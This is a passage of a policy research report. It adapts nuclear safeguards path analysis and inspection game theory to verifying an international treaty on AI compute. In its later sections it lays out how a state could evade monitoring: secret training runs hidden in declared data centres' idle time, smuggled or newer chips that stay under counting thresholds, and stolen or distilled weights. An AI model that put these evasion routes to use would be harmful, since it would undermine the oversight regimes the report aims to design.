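If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of detecting each step, only the short path is tempting, so further effort on the long path would be wasted. On the short path, inspectors could leave one step as it is and reduce the chance of non-detection on the other to below 0.625, which would bring the state's chance of completing both steps undetected below 0.5. Governments could also deter the state without extra inspections by increasing the penalty. With b at 2, the limit for the short path rises to 0.67, above the state's 0.64 chance of going undetected.

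If inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of detecting each step, the state is deterred from both paths, but only just from the short one. If complying also carried a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, with a loss of 0.5 to the state, it would be worth −0.025, slightly worse than cheating on the short path at −0.02.

### Why inspectors might choose at random

These figures are based on a fixed inspection plan. In practice a state can respond to the plan, and inspectors can expect it to. Suppose inspectors can cover only one of the two paths in any year. They would miss a violation on the covered path with probability 0.1 and would always miss one on the other. If they always cover the same path, the state can take the other without risk of detection.

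Inspectors do better by choosing at random, covering the short path 60 per cent of the time and the long path 40 per cent. The state then has a 0.46 chance of going undetected on the short path and a 0.64 chance on the long one. Both chances are below their limits, so a state that knows the odds but not this year's choice does best to comply. Inspectors facing a compliant state also gain nothing by changing the odds. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone.

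The program looks for such an equilibrium across all paths and all combinations of objectives. It then calculates the effectiveness of the inspectors' plan on a scale from 0 per cent, where the state cheats with no chance of being detected, to 100 per cent, where it complies and there are no false alarms. Analysts can repeat the calculation for different budgets to find the cheapest plan that reaches a given effectiveness. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) extended the model to arms control and disarmament treaties, where a path might end in a weapon or some other military capability.

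A small change in the estimated probability of non-detection can change the effectiveness figure abruptly. In the two-path example, suppose inspectors regard a detected violation as half as bad as a missed one. If the probability of non-detection at each step is 0.71, the state takes the short path and effectiveness is about 25 per cent. At 0.70, the state complies and effectiveness is 100 per cent. Nobody can estimate detection at a hidden site to within one percentage point, so a high figure may only mean that an uncertain estimate happened to fall on the side of the limit where the state complies.

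### Estimating detection at undeclared sites

Specialists have generally considered it impossible to assign a probability to finding a hidden plant, which could be anywhere in a country, or a secret import, which could leave evidence anywhere in the world. Listner and colleagues reply that the IAEA must divide its budget between declared and undeclared activities anyway, and cannot justify the split if it can measure results for only one of them. Four years later, the IAEA (2018) included the ability to determine detection probabilities among the 15 highest-priority capabilities in its research plan.

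The Jülich team suggested four ways to make the estimate. The simplest is an analogy with declared facilities, where the team puts the probability of detection at 90 per cent if inspectors apply every available measure. The team assumes the same figure for undeclared sites if analysts apply every measure available there, such as searches of published information. Half the measures would give half the probability, or 45 per cent. The method is easy to understand, but the result is practically impossible to check. The comparison is also doubtful, because inspectors at a declared plant know the address and have an inventory to compare with what they find.

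A Bayesian estimate starts from the indicators in the physical model. Experts judge how often each indicator would appear if a state had a secret plant and how often it would appear without one. Analysts combine these figures with a prior, the probability they gave to a secret plant before seeing the evidence, and raise an alarm if the resulting probability passes a threshold. They can then simulate many cases and count how often a secret plant would fail to trigger the alarm.

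The difficulty is choosing the prior, which is the probability that a state has a secret plant before any indicator is considered. Suppose that an indicator appears in 80 per cent of cases with a secret plant and 10 per cent of cases without one, and that analysts raise an alarm when the probability of a plant reaches 40 per cent. With a prior of 10 per cent, the indicator raises the probability to 47 per cent, so analysts miss only the 20 per cent of plants that do not produce it. With a prior of 1 per cent, the indicator raises the probability to just 7 per cent, so they miss every plant. To avoid discriminating between states, the IAEA would have to use the same prior for all of them, which Listner and colleagues admit "hardly reflects reality".

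The frequentist method estimates the probability of non-detection by dividing the number of past violations that went undetected by the total number of past violations. This needs no theory of how detection works, but there have been few violations, and fewer still of any one kind. Undetected violations are also missing from the records. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) studied ten states that had pursued the bomb and found that none had hidden its activities well enough to avoid suspicion. Treating suspicion as detection would give an estimate of zero, but the study could not have included a state that had kept its programme completely secret.

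In the process approach, analysts look for errors in the inspectorate's own work. They divide it into planning, collecting, processing, analysing and disseminating information, and estimate the chance that each stage causes a violation to be missed. If the stages are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of failure, the overall chance of missing a violation is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. The approach could help a manager see which stage to improve. But someone still has to estimate the error at each stage, and the formula doesn't account for a good analyst noticing what a collector overlooked.

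The Bayesian and process methods are more useful than the other two for deciding which evidence to look for or which part of the work to fix. None of the four gives a figure precise enough to rely on when a path is close to its limit.

### Problems with the scores

The grades also depend on judgement. Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) concluded that assessments of a state's technical capabilities may be less objective than their supporters suggest. They recommended a sounder test of what is technically plausible, a formal way to account for a process's inherent difficulty, and an assessment of how uncertain the collected information is. The Jülich model takes a single grade for each criterion, so an expert who is torn between 1 and 3 enters a 2, the same as an expert who is sure of a 2.

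Averaging the grades can hide an obstacle. A step that is quick and cheap but extremely difficult gets grades of 0, 0 and 3, so it has the same weight as a step graded 1 on all three. Yet a state that cannot overcome the difficulty cannot take the path.

The choice of 0 as the lowest grade matters too, because the model adds up grades over paths of different lengths. A path of two hard steps, each with a weight of 2, scores 4, while a path of four easy steps, each with a weight of two-thirds, scores 2.67, so the longer path ranks first. If experts had numbered the same scale from 1 to 4, every weight would be one higher, the scores would be 6 and 6.67, and the shorter path would rank first, even though nothing about the state had changed. Splitting one step into two has a similar effect, since it usually raises the path score and adds another chance of detection.

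Attractiveness is the best path's score divided by the path's own score, so scores near zero distort it. If two paths score 0.33 and 1, the second has an attractiveness of 0.33. If they score 4.33 and 5, the gap is the same but the second has an attractiveness of 0.87. When the best path scores exactly zero, every path with a higher score has an attractiveness of zero and the best path's own value is undefined. This is most likely in a highly capable state, where many steps deserve a grade of 0.

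The ratio also removes the difference between capable and less capable states. The best path always has an attractiveness of 1, whether it would take a state a few months or require its entire industry. With the same b, the limit on that path is the same for both states. Analysts could give the less capable state a larger b, but they would need to explain why it had more to lose, which is partly a political judgement. The IAEA tries to keep such judgements out of its path analysis.

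Multiplying the non-detection probabilities assumes that detection at each step is independent of detection at the others. This may be wrong, because the same small group of analysts might look for evidence of every step, or the state might have one very good security service protecting all of them. In the extreme case, inspectors who miss one step miss them all. If non-detection at each step is 0.7, it is also 0.7 for the whole path, however long the path is. This is above both limits in the two-path example, so both paths would tempt the state, although under the product rule inspectors deterred it from both. The product can also overstate non-detection, because two weak signals may together be enough for an alarm, like the uranium shortfall and the long-running reactor in the previous section.

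### The routes that states took

Grape and colleagues examined why each of the ten states pursued uranium, plutonium or both early in its programme, which gives some idea of whether states choose as the ranking assumes. Sweden fits the model well. It considered enrichment too difficult and expensive, and planned to make plutonium in reactors using domestic uranium. The United States fits less well, because it did not know which route would work and pursued both at once, whereas the state in the Jülich game picks one path.

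Grape and colleagues found that domestic uranium supplies and the need for secrecy had little influence on the choice of route, while existing nuclear infrastructure and foreign help mattered much more. Israel got a reactor and a reprocessing plant from France. Pakistan began with plutonium, but shifted its main effort to uranium enrichment after the metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge information from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan's network later supplied enrichment technology to North Korea and Iran, and both countries shifted towards uranium. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq found the reactor too hard to replace and turned to enrichment.

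An expert's grades for Pakistan's options in 1972 might have been correct at the time but badly wrong within a few years. The network has an edge for undeclared imports of material, but not for stolen centrifuge designs, which are knowledge. The theft would appear only as lower grades for clandestine enrichment, and only after analysts learned of it and changed the grades. The rankings therefore need frequent updates, and looking for evidence of foreign contacts may be more urgent than reviewing a country's uranium mines again.

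The history is a weaker test of the deterrence condition, because Grape and colleagues did not apply the Jülich model and several of the states made their choices before modern safeguards existed or outside them. Export controls made illicit suppliers more attractive to Pakistan, which is some evidence that states adapt to obstacles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) also argues that a state's strategy depends on how likely it is to be detected. A state may hedge by building up its abilities within a lawful civilian programme, hide a weapons programme, or openly sprint for a bomb.

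Hiding and sprinting call for different rankings. A state that hides may accept a slow path if it is hard to detect, but the Jülich grades always count slowness against a path. A state that sprints cares more about finishing than about avoiding detection, which in the model means a small b. *Prioritizing Acquisition Pathways in the State Level Concept (2012)*, a study plan from Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed ranking paths by a state's capabilities and by assumed proliferation strategies. Analysts could rank the paths once for hiding and once for sprinting, without deciding which the state would choose.

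### Simulating the flow of material

Adding up grades for time also ignores that a state can take several steps at once. If it needs 12 months to irradiate targets and 18 months to build a reprocessing plant, it can do both within 18 months, although adding the times gives 30. It could also obtain 4 kg of plutonium from each of two paths, which together make one significant quantity. A list that treats each path as a separate choice would not show this.

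*Acquisition Pathway Analysis using Fuel Cycle Simulators* (Mummah, Bahran and colleagues, 2019) proposed using software that engineers already used to plan nuclear industries. The simulator, Cyclus, tracks individual batches of material as they move between facilities and change form, and the user can open or close facilities during the run, including clandestine ones. Analysts could therefore estimate how much material a path would yield and by when, and examine several paths that a state follows at once. The team also wanted to use the simulator to study how an inspector might distinguish a diversion of highly enriched uranium from a plant's normal fluctuations.

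In 2019 this was still mostly a plan. Cyclus represented a reactor as a single unit, but a useful path analysis has to distinguish the fresh fuel store, the core and the used fuel pool, because a state could take material from any of them. Modelling each area as a separate facility would have needed few software changes, but would have become unwieldy for a country with many facilities. The team also considered recording the flows inside each facility or building facilities out of smaller units.

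A simulator can replace a vague grade for time with a date and a quantity, which is an improvement for declared plants whose capacity is known. For a hidden plant, the user has to guess its size and opening date, so the results, however precise, are no more reliable than the guess. Simulating the flow of material also does not estimate how likely inspectors are to find the plant.

### Algorithms and expert judgement

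Kim and colleagues wanted evidence before anyone replaced human judgement with algorithms in this work. The best argument for an algorithm is that it searches the whole network. A tired or overconfident analyst may overlook an unfashionable process, as commentators on Iraq dismissed electromagnetic separation, but a program will always include it if it is on the map. Calculation also makes disagreements easier to locate. Two experts who rank a country's paths differently can compare their grades and may find that they disagree only about how hard it would be to build one plant. A state that suspects bias could, in principle, ask for the same calculation that every other state received.

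The results still depend on the formula. Vincze and Nemeth (2014), in *Effect of State-specific Factors on Acquisition Path Ranking*, used a similar Hungarian model, in which material flows through a network of pipes. The ranking depends on which attributes of a process analysts include, which facts about the state they use and how they combine the two, so Vincze and Nemeth set out to test different combinations on hypothetical states. Choosing the formula therefore requires some of the judgements that the algorithm was supposed to replace. As with the IAEA's standard times, a bad choice would affect every country.

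The Jülich team also acknowledges that the parameters affect the results in very complex ways and that users need to understand the model well. An inspector who cannot explain why a path moved from tenth place to second may either ignore the ranking or trust it too much. Researchers could test whether the software makes analysts more consistent by giving several groups the same file on a fictional state, with and without the software, and comparing their answers. Testing whether it makes them more accurate would require real cases in which researchers later learned what the state had been able to do.

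Algorithms are much better suited to finding and ranking paths than to deciding how much inspection is enough. Analysts can vary the grades and see which paths stay near the top without knowing how much a government fears being caught. In the two-path example, the short path has the better score whatever the value of b. But if each step has a 0.7 probability of going undetected, inspectors deter the state when b is 1 but not when b is 0.95.

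## What an AI version would look for, and the map it would need

Analysts can only compare paths that have the same endpoint. For the IAEA, that endpoint is one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. The agency can leave out the rest of the work on a bomb because every nuclear weapon needs this material, producing it takes large plants, and inspectors can weigh it. If inspectors discover a path early, governments also have some time to act before the state turns the metal into a weapon.

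An AI agreement needs a similar end point, and it has to come before the system that the agreement is mainly meant to prevent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors who waited to find such a system would be too late. The end point has to be something that a state must obtain on the way and that an inspector has some chance of recognising.

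### A draft treaty with numbers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that argues nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. Their paper includes a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. The treaty's limits are precise enough for it to serve as a reference agreement for a path analysis.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
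|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The draft also requires states to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

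Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit training compute instead because, as Belfield pointed out, governments can know how much will be used before training starts. They also think a numerical limit prevents arguments about interpretation, and cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous. It is slightly below the training compute of near-leading models as of August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

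The other figures follow from the ceiling and the chip rule. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so sixteen of them at half their top speed perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach the monitoring line of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the monitoring line by accident, and reaching the ceiling with a small undeclared cluster would be impractical. The separate limit on further training covers the 50 to 100 models that developers had already trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many were free to download, so the limit is meant to stop people improving them substantially, but not to stop people using them.

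Scher and colleagues say their numbers are guesses, and other proposals differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists suggested ceilings from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments have used higher figures for milder rules. The EU's AI Act places models above 10²⁵ FLOP in a special risk category, and President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

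Some may object that the ceiling is too strict, since it would outlaw training models comparable to ones that people already use safely. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some benefits, that America would give up its lead in AI, and that governments could abuse the powers the treaty creates. Others may object that the treaty is too lenient, since it lets states keep their chips. A state that openly abandoned the treaty might then train a dangerous model before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues think monitoring can work well enough to make that unnecessary.

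### Three possible end points

The draft suggests the simplest end point, a model trained above the compute ceiling. Inspectors could look for such a training run without examining the model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests estimating a site's operations from its electricity supply, though this may reveal only large violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a more exact method. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors re-run some of the work to check the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

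If the ceiling were the end point, however, the analysis would miss a state that stole a finished model, distilled one, or found a more efficient way to train. Inspectors would also spend time on large models that can do only one harmless thing. The draft allows exemptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, so someone would have to judge what a model is for as well as how much compute it took.

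A dangerous-capability test comes closer to the actual worry. The agreement would list things no unapproved model may be able to do, and an unapproved model that could do them would complete a path. Inspectors would have to know that the state had submitted its real model and not a weaker one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests protected hardware that could show that the tested model is the one in use, without revealing its weights. This would not reveal a model the state keeps hidden, and the test can only identify a dangerous model after the state has built or acquired it.

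The tests are also imprecise. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of how much work a model can do alone. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then calculates the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the 50 per cent time horizon. This measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long it can keep working.

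Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Time horizons on METR's original chart doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, models would pass a limit set at four times today's longest horizon in about eight months.

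Suppose an agreement had set its end point at 24 hours in early 2026. At that time, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), so inspectors could not have said whether the model was over the limit. METR had too few long tasks to tell the strongest models apart, and it later warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Its November update added tasks that would take people far longer.

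Adding more tasks will not remove all the uncertainty, because the times humans take to complete them are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better for measuring how fast models improve than for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. They are also a poor guide to how far a state still has to go, because equal proportional increases are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

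A model can also do well on tests without being able to do the job that worries governments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. None met the institute's standard for employees, not even the two that led its own index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons (the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate) extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google reported from their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

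Tests made of tasks with checkable answers could also miss abilities that are hard to score. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. If models become good at this kind of work, a test made only of coding problems might not show it.

The remaining candidate is possession of a dangerous model's weights, however the state got them. A stolen or distilled model would then complete a path just as a newly trained one would. Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, already goes in this direction. It would ban states from possessing, transferring or using models above its limit, as well as from developing them.

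Inspectors can't see a file from outside, though. They could guard the data centres where approved developers keep their weights, and look elsewhere for the chips a state would need to run a copy. A rule about holding weights wouldn't cover a state that used a foreign model through a paid service, but it would cover people who had downloaded a model and couldn't run it. If the rule included models that were already free to download, huge numbers of people would be in breach on the first day. It would also still need one of the other two candidates to define which models are dangerous.

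### Why a fixed ceiling loses force

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, through better algorithms, data and training techniques. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that these gains are often called algorithmic progress. As they accumulate, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP allows increasingly capable models, even if every state obeys it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three similar estimates of the speed. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed an improvement of about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold. That last estimate measures the cost of running models, not training them, so its agreement with the others means less.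 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the compute needed falls several times over each year, but warns against trusting the specific numbers.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches a far higher figure by instead tracking the smallest training run that had reached each level of ability so far. This is closer to the position of a state trying to match what others have already done. But the result depends on subjective weights for the levels, and some of the gain may come from training on the outputs of stronger models, which would be harder to obtain under an agreement that worked.

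Suppose that some level of ability takes exactly 10²⁴ FLOP on the day the draft treaty comes into force, and nobody changes the ceiling for two years. Given these rates, the last column shows how long a developer would need at the end of those two years to reach that level on 16 H100s, the largest group that the draft leaves unmonitored.

| Fall in compute needed | Total fall over two years | Compute needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s |
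|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| Half every eight months | 8 times | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 91 days |
| 3 times a year | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days |
| 4 times a year | 16 times | 6.3 × 10²² FLOP | 46 days |
| 60 times a year | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 hours |

At three times a year, the outright ban would no longer cover the run. A developer at a declared site would still need the inspectors' approval, but one with 16 hidden chips could finish in less than three months. At 60 times a year, the run would also fall below the monitoring threshold. That rate may well not last, but even the slowest estimated rate would badly weaken the chip rule.

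Scher and colleagues foresaw this. Their draft bans research that would make training much more efficient, and lets the treaty's technical body propose lower limits. The head of that body could lower them immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need approval from both the United States and China. If the limits fell threefold each year to keep pace, after two years states would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than two H100s. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

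Progress under a ceiling might be slower than in the past. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that some better algorithms only emerge at larger scales, so researchers would discover fewer of them if training runs stopped growing. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. Inspectors would have little warning of a secret discovery of that size.

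A model can also become more capable after its main training run. Developers train it further, and since 2024 they have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time these models appeared, at least on subjects such as programming and mathematics. A limit on training covers the operations used in further training, provided someone adds up all the runs, but not those a model uses while it reasons.

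This exposes a weak point in the draft. Scher and colleagues thought that the models existing in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to the creation of superintelligence just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. The evidence has since changed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. A state could therefore use models it already has to find better training methods, which would shorten its other paths. The draft bans such research, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect than a large training run.

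Outsiders can do little to check that result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public may also not know about the best models for a while. METR (2026) recorded observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release, and considered it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. If an agreement defined "dangerous" as better than any public model, the definition would change with every release, and inspectors would compare a state's hidden model with an out-of-date standard.

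### An end point that stays still

The most useful end point for a path analysis combines the second and third candidates. In the AI version, a path is complete when a state holds, without approval, the weights of a further-trained model that is clearly more capable than any model that was free to download when the agreement took effect. The inspectorate would choose a set of tests on that date and record how the best downloadable models scored. A model would count as clearly more capable if it beat those scores by more than the tests' margin of error.

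With this definition, a state doesn't complete a path by downloading an old model, and better algorithms shorten the paths without moving the end point. The compute ceiling becomes a rule about one step on a path. A run above 10²⁴ FLOP would still violate the treaty, just as removing uranium from a declared plant violates a safeguards agreement before the state has enough for a bomb. Detecting such a run would be a technical objective that inspectors could pursue without testing the model.

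An analysis that ends when a state has the model's weights leaves out the use of the model, just as the IAEA's leaves out the construction of the bomb. The omission is riskier for AI, because a state that already has enough chips can start running a finished model almost immediately. Inspectors therefore need to detect the earlier steps, and the map also has to show what happens after the state has the weights.

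### The map

The map below is a new construction and nobody has tested it. It follows the network in the Jülich model, but its nodes are five states of an AI system where the Jülich network has forms of nuclear material:

- chips that the inspectorate is not monitoring;
- an assembled cluster, in which chips have the power, cooling and connections to work together;
- a base model, meaning the weights after the main training run;
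- a further-trained model, which is the end point if it is capable enough;
- a deployed capability, meaning the model running on enough chips to do the work that the agreement is meant to prevent.

The last column gives the closest of the four nuclear step types.

| From | Step | To | Closest nuclear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | Remove them from a monitored site | Unmonitored chips | Diversion |
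| Chips abroad | Smuggle them in | Unmonitored chips | Undeclared import |
| Materials and equipment | Make chips in a hidden plant | Unmonitored chips | Clandestine processing |
| Unmonitored chips | Connect them at a hidden site | Assembled cluster | Clandestine processing |
| Assembled cluster, hidden | Carry out a secret training run | Base model | Clandestine processing |
| Assembled cluster, declared | Disguise a forbidden run as permitted work | Base model | Misuse of a declared facility |
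| Approved weights inside the state | Copy them out of a monitored site | Base or further-trained model | Diversion, although nothing goes missing |
| Weights abroad | Steal them or receive them secretly | Base or further-trained model | Undeclared import, although the owner keeps the original |
| Base model | Train it further beyond the permitted limit | Further-trained model | Misuse or clandestine processing, depending on the site |
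| Base model and another model's answers | Distil the other model's abilities into it | Further-trained model | None |
| Further-trained model | Run it for forbidden work | Deployed capability | Misuse or clandestine processing, depending on the site |

A state that starts with smuggled chips needs four steps to reach the end point: importing the chips, connecting them, training a base model and training it further, while a state that steals a finished model needs only one. A state could also start lawfully in the middle of the map by downloading a base model, then reach the end point by further training or distillation.

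Chips fit the nuclear step types well, because they are physical objects that a state has to move or make. Trained weights fit less well, because copying them leaves nothing missing from the inventory. Distillation has no nuclear counterpart, because the state takes no material or equipment and may buy each answer it collects in an ordinary sale.

Knowledge has no node of its own on the map, so analysts would have to account for it by changing the grades on the steps it makes easier. A researcher who brings a better training method makes several steps easier at once, as stolen centrifuge designs did for Pakistan. A deployed model that helps with AI research has the same effect, so a state's progress along one path can shorten the others.

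## Paths through computing power

To train a forbidden model itself, a state needs chips, electricity and enough time to finish before anyone intervenes. It can use chips it has declared, import others secretly, rent them abroad or make its own. How visible each option is depends largely on how many chips the state must run and for how long.

### How long a training run takes

The length of a run is its training compute divided by the amount of work the chips do each second:

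T = C / (N × s × u)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips reach. Utilisation is below 100 per cent partly because chips wait for data from memory or from each other. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) assumed 40 per cent utilisation for an H100 training a model. The H100's top speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at that utilisation it delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴. The calculations for the draft treaty's 16-chip limit used a rate 2.5 times as high, based on assumptions of simpler arithmetic and better utilisation.

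The table compares a very large run with one at the draft treaty's ceiling. The costs use the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The power figures scale down an estimate from *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) that $2.5 billion worth of AI servers would need more than 100 megawatts.

| | Very large run | Run at the draft ceiling |
|---|---|---|
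| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Combined effective speed | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Time | 5 million seconds (58 days) | 2.5 million seconds (29 days) |
| Cost of the chips | $1.6 billion | $31 million |
| Power | More than 60 megawatts | More than 1 megawatt |

The larger run needs a purchase large enough that suppliers would remember it, and as much electricity as a sizeable town. The smaller one needs about 125 servers, which could fit in an ordinary commercial building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so a run at the draft ceiling could be too small for the methods it describes.

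The smaller run also leaves little time to act. The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, but inspectors who visited this cluster once a month might arrive just before the run began and just after it ended. A state can use fewer chips if it accepts a longer run. With 100 chips, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 289 days, so inspectors would have more time but far fewer chips to look for.

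Newer chips reduce the numbers further. The conversions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that one Nvidia B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, does the work of about 2.5 H100s. A state could therefore complete the smaller run in 29 days with 400 B200s, and the larger one in 58 days with 20,000. A single server with eight B200s would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored group. Inspectors would miss this change if they counted chips or servers without accounting for their speed. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed.

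### Five paths

The five paths below are new and based on the map in the previous section. All of them end with further training, which adds little time because 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit for that stage, 10²³ FLOP, in three days.

| Path | Steps before further training | Step hardest to hide | Technical objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training on declared chips | Run forbidden training at a monitored site | The training run | Detect undeclared use of declared chips |
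| Undeclared import | Buy chips abroad, bring them in, connect them, train | The purchase | Detect chips missing from their recorded location |
| Undeclared data centre | Gather chips already in the country, supply power and cooling, train | The power supply, if the site is large | Detect undeclared sites with large computing capacity |
| Rented computing power | Rent chips in another country, train remotely, bring the weights home | The use of the chips, which the foreign operator can measure | Detect forbidden training by remote customers |
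| Domestic chip production | Obtain equipment, make chips, connect them, train | The factory and its equipment | Detect undeclared production and missing output |

A state that secretly imports or makes chips also needs somewhere to run them. Finding undeclared data centres would therefore help detect three of the paths, much as finding undeclared reprocessing helps detect every path to plutonium.

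### Forbidden training on declared chips

A state with lawful data centres already has the chips, power and staff for this path. It doesn't need to buy or build anything, so the path takes no longer than the training run.

The run may be tiny compared with the permitted work. Suppose inspectors monitor 100,000 H100s in one country. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 of them would use about 1 per cent of the chips' time during the month it took, and less than 0.1 per cent over a year. To detect it, inspectors who checked the accounts annually would have to explain all but a thousandth of the chip-hours. Idle time, breakdowns and repeated jobs could easily exceed that and hide the run, just as measurement error can hide a small shortfall of uranium.

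Inspectors could use cloud companies' billing records now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, because the companies already log how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can also classify a data centre's work from signals such as power use and network traffic. In tests on ten model designs, it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Those tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to mislead it. Recognising training is also not enough at a declared site, where inspectors must tell forbidden training from permitted training.

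Meters inside the chips would give a more direct count. The same study cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also discusses devices that inspectors could attach to existing chips to record the data passing between them or measure their power use. According to the paper, states could probably evade these devices, and any meters in the chips, until researchers solve several engineering problems.

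The measures that can be introduced most quickly rely on people. Engineers at a declared site may notice that a job does not match its description, so an agreement could protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview staff. It is hard to predict how well these measures would work, because that depends on how many people the state needs for the run and how loyal they are.

### Undeclared import of chips

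Most evidence on this path comes from American export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. China never agreed to these controls, and Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is legal there. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that independent entrepreneurs, more than sophisticated state-backed networks, were behind the smuggling at the time. Under an agreement with inspections, the Chinese government would have to hide the trade on its own territory, which should make the trade harder. But a government could also organise imports on a larger scale than private traders.

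The path can be quick. Grunewald and Fist describe a Chinese company that bought about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. In 2024, smuggled chips generally took weeks to arrive. At 40 per cent utilisation, the company's H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

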